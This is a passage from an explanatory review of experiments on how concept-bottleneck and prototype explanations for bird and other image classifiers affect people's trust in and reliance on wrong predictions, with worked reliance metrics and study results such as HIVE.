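# Overtrust and miscalibrated reliance caused by concept and prototype explanations

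## What concept and prototype explanations show, and how misplaced reliance is measured

Some image classifiers add a concept or prototype explanation to the label they predict. A concept explanation lists human-understandable features that the model detected in the picture. A prototype explanation shows training images, or patches of them, that the model rates as similar to the picture. Designers add these explanations so that people can check a prediction before acting on it. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether people manage to do so, with mixed results. In several experiments, participants accepted wrong predictions that came with an explanation, or grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

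Many of these experiments use photographs of birds because most people cannot name the species and have to rely on the model's output. A common source is CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with annotated visual attributes. Suppose a walker photographs a Savannah sparrow, and a classifier wrongly labels it a Le Conte's sparrow. One version of the program shows patches from training photographs of Le Conte's sparrows beside the label, each paired with a similar-looking region of the walker's picture. Another version shows a list of features: warm-coloured eyebrow detected, white throat detected, striped chest not detected. The walker does not know the species and has to accept or reject the label. The patches do look like the photograph, and the throat is white. The stripes on the chest are also visible, although the list marks them as not detected.

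### How the two kinds of model arrive at a label

ProtoPNet is the prototype classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). A neural network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region of the picture. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest region from a real training photograph of the same species, which is why it can later display the prototype as a picture. For a new photograph it measures how far each prototype lies from every region and keeps the best match:

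similarity of prototype p = the largest value, over all regions z, of log [ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. A close match gives a high score, and a distant one gives a score near zero. The score of a species is then a weighted sum over all prototypes:

score of class k = Σ (weight of prototype j for class k) × (similarity of prototype j)

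Training starts with a weight of 1 between each species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between each species and those of other species, then adjusts these weights in a final stage. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a photograph scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. If the model had only these two prototypes and kept its starting weights, the clay-coloured sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. These scores convert to probabilities of about 98% and 2%.

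The real model has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes the explanation of a single prediction as ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps that mark the matching regions, similarity scores and weights. A reader cannot tell whether a similarity score of 3.954 is high without seeing other scores, so in practice readers are persuaded mostly by the paired pictures.

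A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, takes a different route. Koh and colleagues set out the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model, g, converts the input x into values for a fixed list of concepts, and another part, f, computes the label from those values:

y = f(g(x))

The label depends on the picture only through the concepts. Whatever g fails to detect, f cannot use.

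Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model of this kind for the two sparrows in the walker's case. It uses six concepts, including "striped chest", "white throat" and "warm-coloured eyebrow", and f is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted concepts and turns the sum into a probability. With invented weights, a striped chest might add 2 to the score for Savannah sparrow, a white throat add 1 and a warm-coloured eyebrow subtract 2. If g detects the throat and the eyebrow but misses the stripes, the score is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a 27% probability of Savannah sparrow, so the model outputs "Le Conte's". If g had detected the stripes, the score would have been +1, the probability 73% and the label correct.

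Bogani and colleagues designed a screen that shows the user the photograph, the predicted label and six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for the rest. In some versions of such a system, the user can also change a box, which is called an intervention, and the model then recomputes its label. In principle, a single wrong box can account for a wrong label, and the user may find it by comparing the boxes with the photograph. With a ProtoPNet explanation, the user instead has to judge how strongly a resemblance between two image patches supports the label, because the explanation contains no plainly false statement.

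### Trust, confidence and reliance

Trust, confidence and reliance need separate measures here, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday language. Trust is a person's attitude towards the model. Confidence, as most of these experiments use the word, is how sure a person is of a particular answer. Reliance is whether the person follows or overrides a prediction. Bogani and colleagues recorded all three in the same sessions. Participants chose a species for each photograph, rated their confidence on a 13-point scale whose midpoint stood for a guess, and filled in an eight-item questionnaire about the system at the end.

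The distinction between trust and reliance matters because someone may distrust a system and still follow it for lack of anything better, or think highly of it and overrule it on one picture. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. That task involved language models rather than bird photographs, so the exact figure may not carry over.

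Overreliance is following a wrong prediction, and its rate is the share of wrong predictions that a person follows. Underreliance is rejecting a correct prediction. Appropriate reliance is following correct predictions and overriding wrong ones. The overall rate of agreement with the model does not distinguish these, because a person who accepts every prediction scores 100% however accurate the model is.

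Agreement also does not distinguish people who adopted the AI's answer from people who would have given the same answer anyway, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A walker who already thought the bird was a Le Conte's sparrow has not relied on the program in any strong sense by agreeing with it. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before they show the prediction and again afterwards. They can then compute a "switch fraction", the share of cases in which the person changes an initial answer to adopt the AI's. For answers on a continuous scale, "weight of advice" measures how far the person moves towards the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected both a first and a final answer.

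A switch can still be for better or worse. Schemmer and colleagues, whose scheme of 2023 Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the 22 experiments, therefore split the cases by who was right at the start. They defined two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

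relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows them alongside the simpler definitions for every combination of first answer, prediction and final answer.

| First answer | Prediction | Final answer | Simple definition | In Schemmer's scheme |
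|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out |
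| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out |

The two approaches differ most in the last row. A person who misidentifies the bird, sees the model make the same mistake and keeps their answer counts as overreliant under the simple definition. Schemmer's ratios exclude this case because nobody can observe whether the model influenced the decision. Excluding such cases shrinks the sample. If a model errs on two pictures out of ten and the person is initially right on only one of those two, relative self-reliance is calculated from a single decision.

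The two ratios are kept separate rather than averaged because a single design change can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern for explanations that contained examples.

### Telling right from wrong, and simply accepting more

A person can reject more wrong predictions by getting better at spotting them, or by rejecting more predictions of every sort. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, took this view of people who watch for faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, worked it into formulas for advice. Call H the share of right predictions that a person accepts and F the share of wrong predictions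 that the person accepts, which is the overreliance rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is how well a person separates right from wrong predictions, and it is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. The criterion c measures acceptance bias, the general tendency to accept predictions whether or not they are right. It is negative when the person leans towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

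To illustrate the measures, imagine that Anna, Ben and Carla each see a model's predictions for ten photographs, each showing one of two sparrow species. The model is right on eight and wrong on two, the same proportion that Bogani and colleagues used. Anna accepts every prediction. Ben and Carla both reject the two wrong predictions, but Ben accepts seven of the eight right ones and Carla accepts only six. Because there are only two species, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer.

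| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.63 | −1.28 |
| Ben | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.93 | 0.00 |
| Carla | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0% | 25% | 1.56 | +0.19 |

Anna and Carla are equally accurate but fail in opposite ways. Anna's 80% is the model's own accuracy, so she would have scored 50% with a model that was right half the time.

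Anna accepted every prediction, so she showed no discrimination, and her d′ of 0.63 results from the small numbers. A share of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so analysts adjust it. The table uses the correction in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. That turns Anna's 8 of 8 into 94% and her 2 of 2 into 83%, and the gap between them looks like skill. The correction in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces only the extreme shares, and applying it separately to the eight right and two wrong predictions gives Anna an even higher d′ of 0.86. With two model errors per person, an individual d′ is almost useless, and conclusions have to rest on many participants together. The bird experiment of Bogani and colleagues had 342 participants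 in four groups, which gives each group about 170 decisions on wrong predictions.

Accuracy, H and F are tied together. If p is the share of predictions that are right, then in a task with two possible answers:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Suppose an explanation makes people accept a model's predictions ten percentage points more often, whether the predictions are right or wrong. If the model is right with probability p, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) times ten points. With a model that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by six points, even though they are no better at catching errors and overreliance has risen by ten points. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people used an explanation to check the model's predictions.

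*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on natural-language explanations, found a similar pattern. Adding explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants were following the advice a little more often, and the advice was mostly right. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Testing for that difference serves much the same purpose as comparing d′, but does not require a reliable score for each person.

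Published values of d′ and c also depend on which cases a study includes. Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's. Across ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, people adopted right advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and were markedly reluctant to accept either. The same people would have looked far more accepting if the calculation had included cases where they and the AI agreed from the start. Neither calculation is wrong, but a reader comparing c across studies has to check which cases each one included.

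The ten photographs come from a task with two possible answers. If all 200 species were options, a person who rejected a wrong label would still have to find the right one.

Confidence can change while all of these measures stay the same. Suppose Anna sees ten photographs with only the model's labels, accepts every label, and reports an average confidence of 70%. She then sees ten comparable photographs with matching patches beside each label, again accepts every label, and reports an average of 90%. Both times, her accuracy is 100% where the model was right, 0% where it was wrong, and 80% overall. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so Anna went from ten points underconfident to ten points overconfident without changing any decision. Whether such a rise does harm depends on which answers it affects. If her confidence had risen only on the eight right answers, her ratings would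 have become more informative. Experimenters therefore have to report confidence separately for right and wrong answers to learn anything from it.

### Which part of the effect belongs to the explanation

People follow some wrong predictions even without an explanation, so an experiment on prototype explanations needs a label-only condition, in which other participants, assigned at random, see the same predictions and nothing else. Suppose the participants who see prototypes follow 60% of the wrong predictions. If the label-only group follows 35%, the prototypes have added 25 percentage points of overreliance. If it follows 58%, they have added almost nothing. If it follows 75%, the prototypes have helped people resist errors, even though those who see them still follow most of the wrong predictions.

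To measure the effect of the prediction itself, a study needs a group that classifies the pictures unaided as well as a label-only group. Suppose the unaided group chooses the wrong species 40% of the time on pictures that the model gets wrong, while the label-only group follows 58% of the wrong predictions and the prototype group follows 60%. Of the 60 points, 40 correspond to mistakes that people make without any help, 18 to the effect of seeing a label and 2 to the effect of the prototypes. These are net figures for whole groups and cannot be used to identify which participants were misled.

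The 40 points in this example are plausible, because pictures that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which one person was right and the AI was wrong, and asked what a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would choose. The second person was right only 47% of the time, and otherwise made the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it.

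Asking each person for a first answer serves a similar purpose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the person's prior prediction provides a baseline for judging how they used the AI's recommendation. Where an experiment shows the AI's prediction from the outset, an unaided group's answers can replace the first answers. Berger and colleagues did this for three of their sources. For each case, they took the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI and calculated how much of that disagreement disappeared among the people who saw its advice.

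Bogani and colleagues compared four groups. One worked unaided, one saw only the predicted label, one saw the label and the detected concepts, and one could also change the concepts. Each group after the first had one more element than the group before it, so the difference between the two estimates the effect of that element. They contrast this design with an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues, in which people with expertise in dermatology worked with a CBM. That experiment had no unaided group, no label-only group and no group that saw concepts without being able to change them, so it cannot separate the effects of the prediction, the explanation and the intervention.

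## 2019 to 2021: the promise of justified trust and the first contrary experiments

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet as a model that reasons much as people do. A birdwatcher explains an identification by pointing to the head or the wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical ones. ProtoPNet similarly compares an image with its prototypes. Chen and colleagues contrasted this with post hoc explanations, which researchers fit to a trained model and which may not match how it reached its answer. ProtoPNet computes the label from the comparisons it displays, so in their view the resemblance to known cases is a "justification for classification".

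The evidence for ProtoPNet concerned only the model. On cropped bird photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. Worked examples showed how it reached individual predictions. In one, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker received a similarity score of 6.499 when compared with a prototype head. The paper's main text contains no claim about trust and no experiment with people.

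*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Cynthia Rudin of the ProtoPNet team co-wrote, argues that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and can equally well produce distrust, because they permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". Experiments can test whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model. If they do, people who see explanations should follow fewer wrong predictions than people who see only the predicted label, without rejecting more correct ones. If they follow more of both, the explanations have only made the model more persuasive.

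### Corrections from an oracle

Koh and colleagues made a more direct claim about people in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, writing that interventions would enable "more effective human-model collaboration". They thought this would be especially useful where people can recognise a concept, such as wing colour, more easily than the exact species.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea without users, using an oracle, a program that replaces the model's value for a concept with the true one. In one task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs. When the oracle supplied just two of the ten, the model's typical error fell from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird photographs also rose substantially, but only after the oracle corrected several groups of attributes.

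Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic. The oracle makes no errors about attributes, and it assigns the same attributes to every bird of a species because the team had replaced the individual annotations with the majority value for each species. The X-ray results are closer to a real collaboration, since most of the substituted values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues took these results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said a definitive answer would require more careful human studies.

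A real user has to notice which concepts are wrong, leave the others alone and then judge the new label. The bird models got about 3% of 112 attributes wrong, or between three and four per photograph. A person who checked all 112 and misjudged 5% of them would leave five or six wrong, more than the model did. Even true values do not always help. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with a heavy emphasis on predicting the grade correctly, and its internal values no longer matched the named concepts well. Replacing them with the true values slightly increased the model's error.

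Five years later, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) still described the human evidence for better collaboration as limited.

### Misread digits and their nearest neighbours

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested explanations that resemble ProtoPNet's. They asked people to judge a neural network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The explanations came from a "twin system", in which the network classifies the image and a more transparent program retrieves similar training images. These count as prototype explanations in the broad sense because they show people training examples that resemble the input. Unlike ProtoPNet's explanations, they show whole images rather than patches, and the network does not use the retrieved examples to reach its answer.

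The two experiments had 349 participants in all. Ford and colleagues varied whether nearest-neighbour examples accompanied the classifications and how often the classifier was wrong. Participants rated how correct the classifications were, and how correct, reasonable and trustworthy the classifier was as a whole. In both experiments, they rated misclassifications as more correct when they saw examples. Once the classifier erred on more than 4% of the images, they rated it as less correct, less reasonable and less trustworthy.

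*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, a later journal article by Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), reports three user studies, with separate ratings of correctness and reasonableness for individual classifications. Kenny and colleagues found that the explanations affected only how people perceived the errors, so a questionnaire about trust in the system would have missed the effect.

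Ford and colleagues suggest that an example can make an error look reasonable. Suppose the network reads a sloppy 7 as a 1. Shown alone, this is plainly a mistake. If the viewer also sees the nearest training images, all labelled 1 and all with the same slanted stroke, the network appears to have treated similar images consistently. The fault then seems to lie in the handwriting or in mislabelled training images.

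This is doubtful evidence of overreliance, because the participants rated the classifier's answers without having to act on them. They could also read the digits themselves, so a higher rating does not mean that anyone mistook the 7 for a 1. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), describes the errors as seeming "less incorrect", which fits the result better than "more correct". Some leniency may even be justified, because misreading an ambiguous digit is weaker evidence against a classifier than misreading a clear one.

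The same leniency could do more harm where people cannot check the answer. Someone who cannot tell two sparrows apart cannot judge the label independently of the neighbours, so making the label seem slightly more plausible might be enough for them to accept it. The digit experiments could not test this because every participant was in effect an expert at reading digits. Ford and Keane (2022) later remarked that very few studies of explanations had considered how much participants knew about the subject.

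### Similar meals and lists of ingredients

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal, 18 of them right and six wrong, and supported it with one of two types of explanation. One showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar and that fell on the same side of the threshold. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

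The four plates work much like a prototype explanation, and the listed ingredients work much like a concept explanation, although no prototype network or CBM produced them. Both could reveal the AI's mistakes. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the AI showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce as similar examples. In another case, it listed avocado and bacon where the photograph showed apples and beets.

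Of the 102 participants, 18 worked unaided, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations, which used plates half the time and ingredients the other half. The table gives the averages for those 65. The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had followed its recommendation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
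| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 37% | 52% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed plates, and they followed more of its wrong recommendations. That increase was larger than chance would explain, but the difference on right recommendations was not. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones, was about 1.1 with the plates and 0.8 with the ingredients. The response bias c was about −0.2 with the plates and −0.5 with the ingredients, which means people also leaned more towards accepting recommendations when they saw the ingredients.

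The comparison with the label-only group is harder to interpret. Participants were right 46% of the time unaided, 68% with the recommendation alone and 74% with explanations. Their trust also rose, from 3.17 with the recommendation alone to 3.56 with explanations. Greater acceptance of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, could explain the six-point gain in accuracy. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so accepting them 12 percentage points more often would be enough to add six points. Buçinca and colleagues separate right from wrong recommendations only for the two types of explanation, so their results show that one format led to more overreliance than the other, but not whether either was better or worse than no explanation.

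Buçinca and colleagues mainly criticized the way researchers evaluate explanations. A common method is a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. In a separate experiment with 183 participants, people predicted the simulated AI's decisions equally well with both formats but trusted it more when it showed similar plates, the opposite of the preference in the real task. Near-identical repeats of both experiments gave the same main results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when judging a meal they can accept the recommendation without thinking about the ingredients. In 2021, Buçinca tested interfaces that demand more thought.

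In a small follow-up, eleven people did the meal task in person while thinking aloud. Many said that errors were easier to spot with the plates, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when shown plates than when shown ingredients. Some had not noticed that the meal differed from the four examples, and others thought it similar enough. When an error seemed reasonable for an AI to make, they expressed less distrust on later questions, which resembles the leniency of the people who rated misread digits. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking aloud may itself have changed how much thought participants gave to the explanations. With so few people, the follow-up is weak evidence against the online result, but it suggests that similar pictures, which can help people notice errors, can also lead them to accept wrong recommendations.

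### More agreement with right and wrong advice

The largest of these early experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, presented at a conference in 2021), had 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was a written argument of at most two sentences. Neither type of explanation used concepts or prototypes.

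In eight earlier studies, including the one with the meals, people helped by an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they could improve simply by deferring to it more. Bansal and colleagues saw this as a weakness in the evidence that explanations help. They therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI. Their comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This is a stricter baseline than the recommendation alone, because people can already see from a low confidence that the AI may be wrong.

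On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working unaided. When highlights for the predicted answer were added, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer made participants more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the average stayed stable. Overreliance can rise considerably with little change in overall accuracy when the AI is usually right. In the beer set, it was right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 cancels a loss of about five points on the eight.

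On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have come to discount the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes, since most people found the items it got wrong easy and participants learned after every item whether they had been right. The abstract's claim that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness" is therefore too general for the paper's own data.

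Better explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tested a version that replaced the machine's highlights with phrases picked by one of them, acting as an expert. It also showed the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. As with the ingredient lists, participants' approval did not reflect their performance. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

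None of these experiments gave people explanations from ProtoPNet. The digit studies used whole images retrieved by a separate program, the meal study used photographs chosen for a simulated AI, and the text studies had no images. ProtoPNet shows small matched patches instead, and its label depends on them. The finer detail might help the user notice a bad match, or the resemblance might make a wrong label more convincing. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, found no follow-up work on ProtoPNet before 2021. In December 2021, Kim and colleagues posted their experiments on how people use its explanations.

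## 2022: the HIVE experiments on prototype explanations

Kim and colleagues at Princeton University published the final version of their work at a computer vision conference in 2022. They say they were the first to test ProtoPNet's explanations on people. They observed that researchers had often argued for explanation methods with a few examples; Chen and colleagues' woodpecker is one such example. They wanted a test that a method could fail, and they called it HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations).

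Kim and colleagues argue that users should be able to understand an explanation and use it to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. HIVE has two tasks. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and judge whether the prediction is right. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four possible labels and pick the one they think is right.

### Four methods and 19 studies

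HIVE consists of 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. Eleven studies used bird photographs from CUB, and five of those tested prototype explanations. The other eight studies used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, and tested only heat maps.

Two of the four methods produce heat maps, which colour the regions of a picture that count towards a label. GradCAM derives its map from an ordinary classifier after the classifier has chosen a label. BagNet scores small regions separately and adds the scores to choose the label, so its map shows the evidence that determined the label. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are prototype models. Nauta and colleagues introduced ProtoTree in 2021.

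ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, the program finds the region of the photograph that best matches that node's prototype. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it marks the prototype as present and follows one branch; otherwise it marks it as absent and follows the other. The path ends at a species. The tree in HIVE had 511 nodes, but a single prediction passes through only a few of them. One sample screen lists nine comparisons, eight of which ended in "absent", so the explanation for that label consisted mostly of features the program had not found in the photograph.

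Kim and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. According to *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, all of them were based in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 jobs on the site and had an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Each study used ten sets of pictures, and five people worked through each set.

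### Judging a single prediction

Each participant in the ProtoPNet agreement study first read a description of the model in everyday language, with "previously-seen photos" in place of terms such as "training set". They also saw two sample explanations, one for a correct prediction and one for an incorrect one. They then saw ten bird photographs, one at a time and in random order. The model had labelled five correctly and five incorrectly.

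Each photograph appeared beside a label such as "Species 90". Kim and colleagues had replaced the species names with numbers so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge of birds. The prototypes of that species appeared below the label, each paired with the region of the photograph that the model had matched to it. Participants rated the similarity of each pair on a scale from 1 to 4. They then judged whether the prediction was correct, choosing one of four answers: fairly confident that it is incorrect, somewhat confident that it is incorrect, somewhat confident that it is correct, or fairly confident that it is correct. Either of the last two answers counts as accepting the prediction.

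The similarity ratings made participants look at every part of the explanation, so they could hardly ignore it the way Buçinca and colleagues suspected people did in their meal experiment. The model had 1,669 prototypes for 200 species, or about eight per species, so each participant compared about 80 pairs of patches over ten photographs. Someone using a bird app would probably look less carefully.

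The table gives the results for the bird photographs. The last two columns show the average rating of the predictions on a scale of 1 to 4, where 2.5 is the midpoint.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Average rating when right | Average rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
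| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 3.0 | 2.7 |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that people given explanations tend to believe a prediction even if it is wrong. The term is a little misleading, since confirmation bias usually means favouring evidence for something one already believes. The table records only whether participants accepted the predictions, and nobody asked them what they believed beforehand.

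For ProtoPNet, the claim that participants leaned towards believing errors is also stronger than the data support. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 53.6% extends about ten points either way and includes 50%. Their average rating of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions was 2.4, slightly on the side of "incorrect". As a group, they were therefore undecided about its errors. The claim is better supported for ProtoTree and GradCAM, where the confidence intervals stay above 50%.

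The wide variation also means the average describes few individuals well. Each person judged only five wrong predictions, so even if everyone had the same 53.6% chance of accepting an error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 22 points. The observed 36 points suggest that some people accepted nearly everything while others were much more suspicious, or that some sets of pictures were much harder than others.

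### How much an acceptance is worth

Kim and colleagues do not report discrimination or acceptance bias, but the formulas for d′ and c give estimates of both from the acceptance rates in the table. The estimates are approximate because they come from group averages. When people differ in their readiness to accept, these averages tend to understate how well a typical person discriminates.

The last two columns of the second table show how useful these judgements would be with a more realistic share of errors. Half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, but the ProtoPNet in HIVE was right on 79.9% of the bird test photographs and the ProtoTree on 81.7%. The columns therefore assume that the model is right 80% of the time and that participants accept right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment.

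| Explanation | d′ | c | Chance that an accepted prediction is right | Chance that a rejected prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.53 | −0.35 | 84.5% | 69.8% |
| ProtoTree | 0.09 | −0.37 | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| GradCAM | 0.15 | −0.52 | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| BagNet | 0.50 | −0.44 | 84.0% | 69.7% |

Suppose ProtoPNet labels 1,000 photographs, 800 of them correctly. Participants would accept about 586 of the 800 correct labels and 107 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 693 labels they accept, about 84.5% would be correct, compared with 80% of all labels. A participant's approval therefore raises the chance that a label is correct by 4.5 percentage points. With ProtoTree, it raises the chance by only 0.8 points.

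Rejections are no more reliable. Participants would reject 307 of ProtoPNet's 1,000 labels, and 214 of those labels would be correct. Their decisions to accept or reject would be right for about 678 photographs, while accepting every label would be right for 800. The rejections could still help select labels for expert review. An ornithologist who checked every rejected label would review 31% of the photographs and find 46% of the errors. With ProtoTree, she would review 35% of the photographs and find 37% of the errors, only slightly more than she would find in a random selection of the same size.

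These figures depend on people behaving the same way when errors are rarer. People might well accept more predictions, both correct and incorrect, after a run of good ones.

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree differed more in how well participants could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones than in how readily participants accepted predictions overall. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted correct predictions more often than incorrect ones by 19.6 percentage points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. With ProtoTree, the gap was 3.2 points. Kim and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 53.6% for the ProtoTree study, slightly above the 51.6% obtained by averaging the rates in the table. In a further ProtoTree study, participants saw the model's sequence of steps and marked the first one they disagreed with, and their accuracy was 52.8%. Neither 53.6% nor 52.8% differs significantly from the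 50% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues used a warm-up exercise to check whether participants understood decision trees. The exercise used a small tree that sorted fruit by colour, count and shape. Participants were walked through one example and then asked questions about others, and 86.5% of their answers were right. Kim and colleagues conclude that a failure to understand trees does not explain the poor results. The exercise supports that conclusion, but it was much easier than the real task. Participants could easily see whether a fruit was yellow, but whether a patch of grey feathers counted as "present" in a photograph depended on a similarity threshold they had no way of knowing.

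### Choosing among four explanations

In the agreement task, people who are inclined to accept the model's predictions can accept every one. The distinction task prevents this because participants must choose one of four labels. For each photograph in the ProtoPNet study, they saw the explanations for the model's four highest-scoring species, in random order and without the scores. They rated the similarity of each pair of patches and then picked the species they thought was right. The instructions told them that random guessing would get 25% correct and that they would earn a reward for doing better.

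Because explanations for four species contain about 33 pairs of patches, Kim and colleagues cut the number of photographs to four and used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. A session still took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as with the heat maps.

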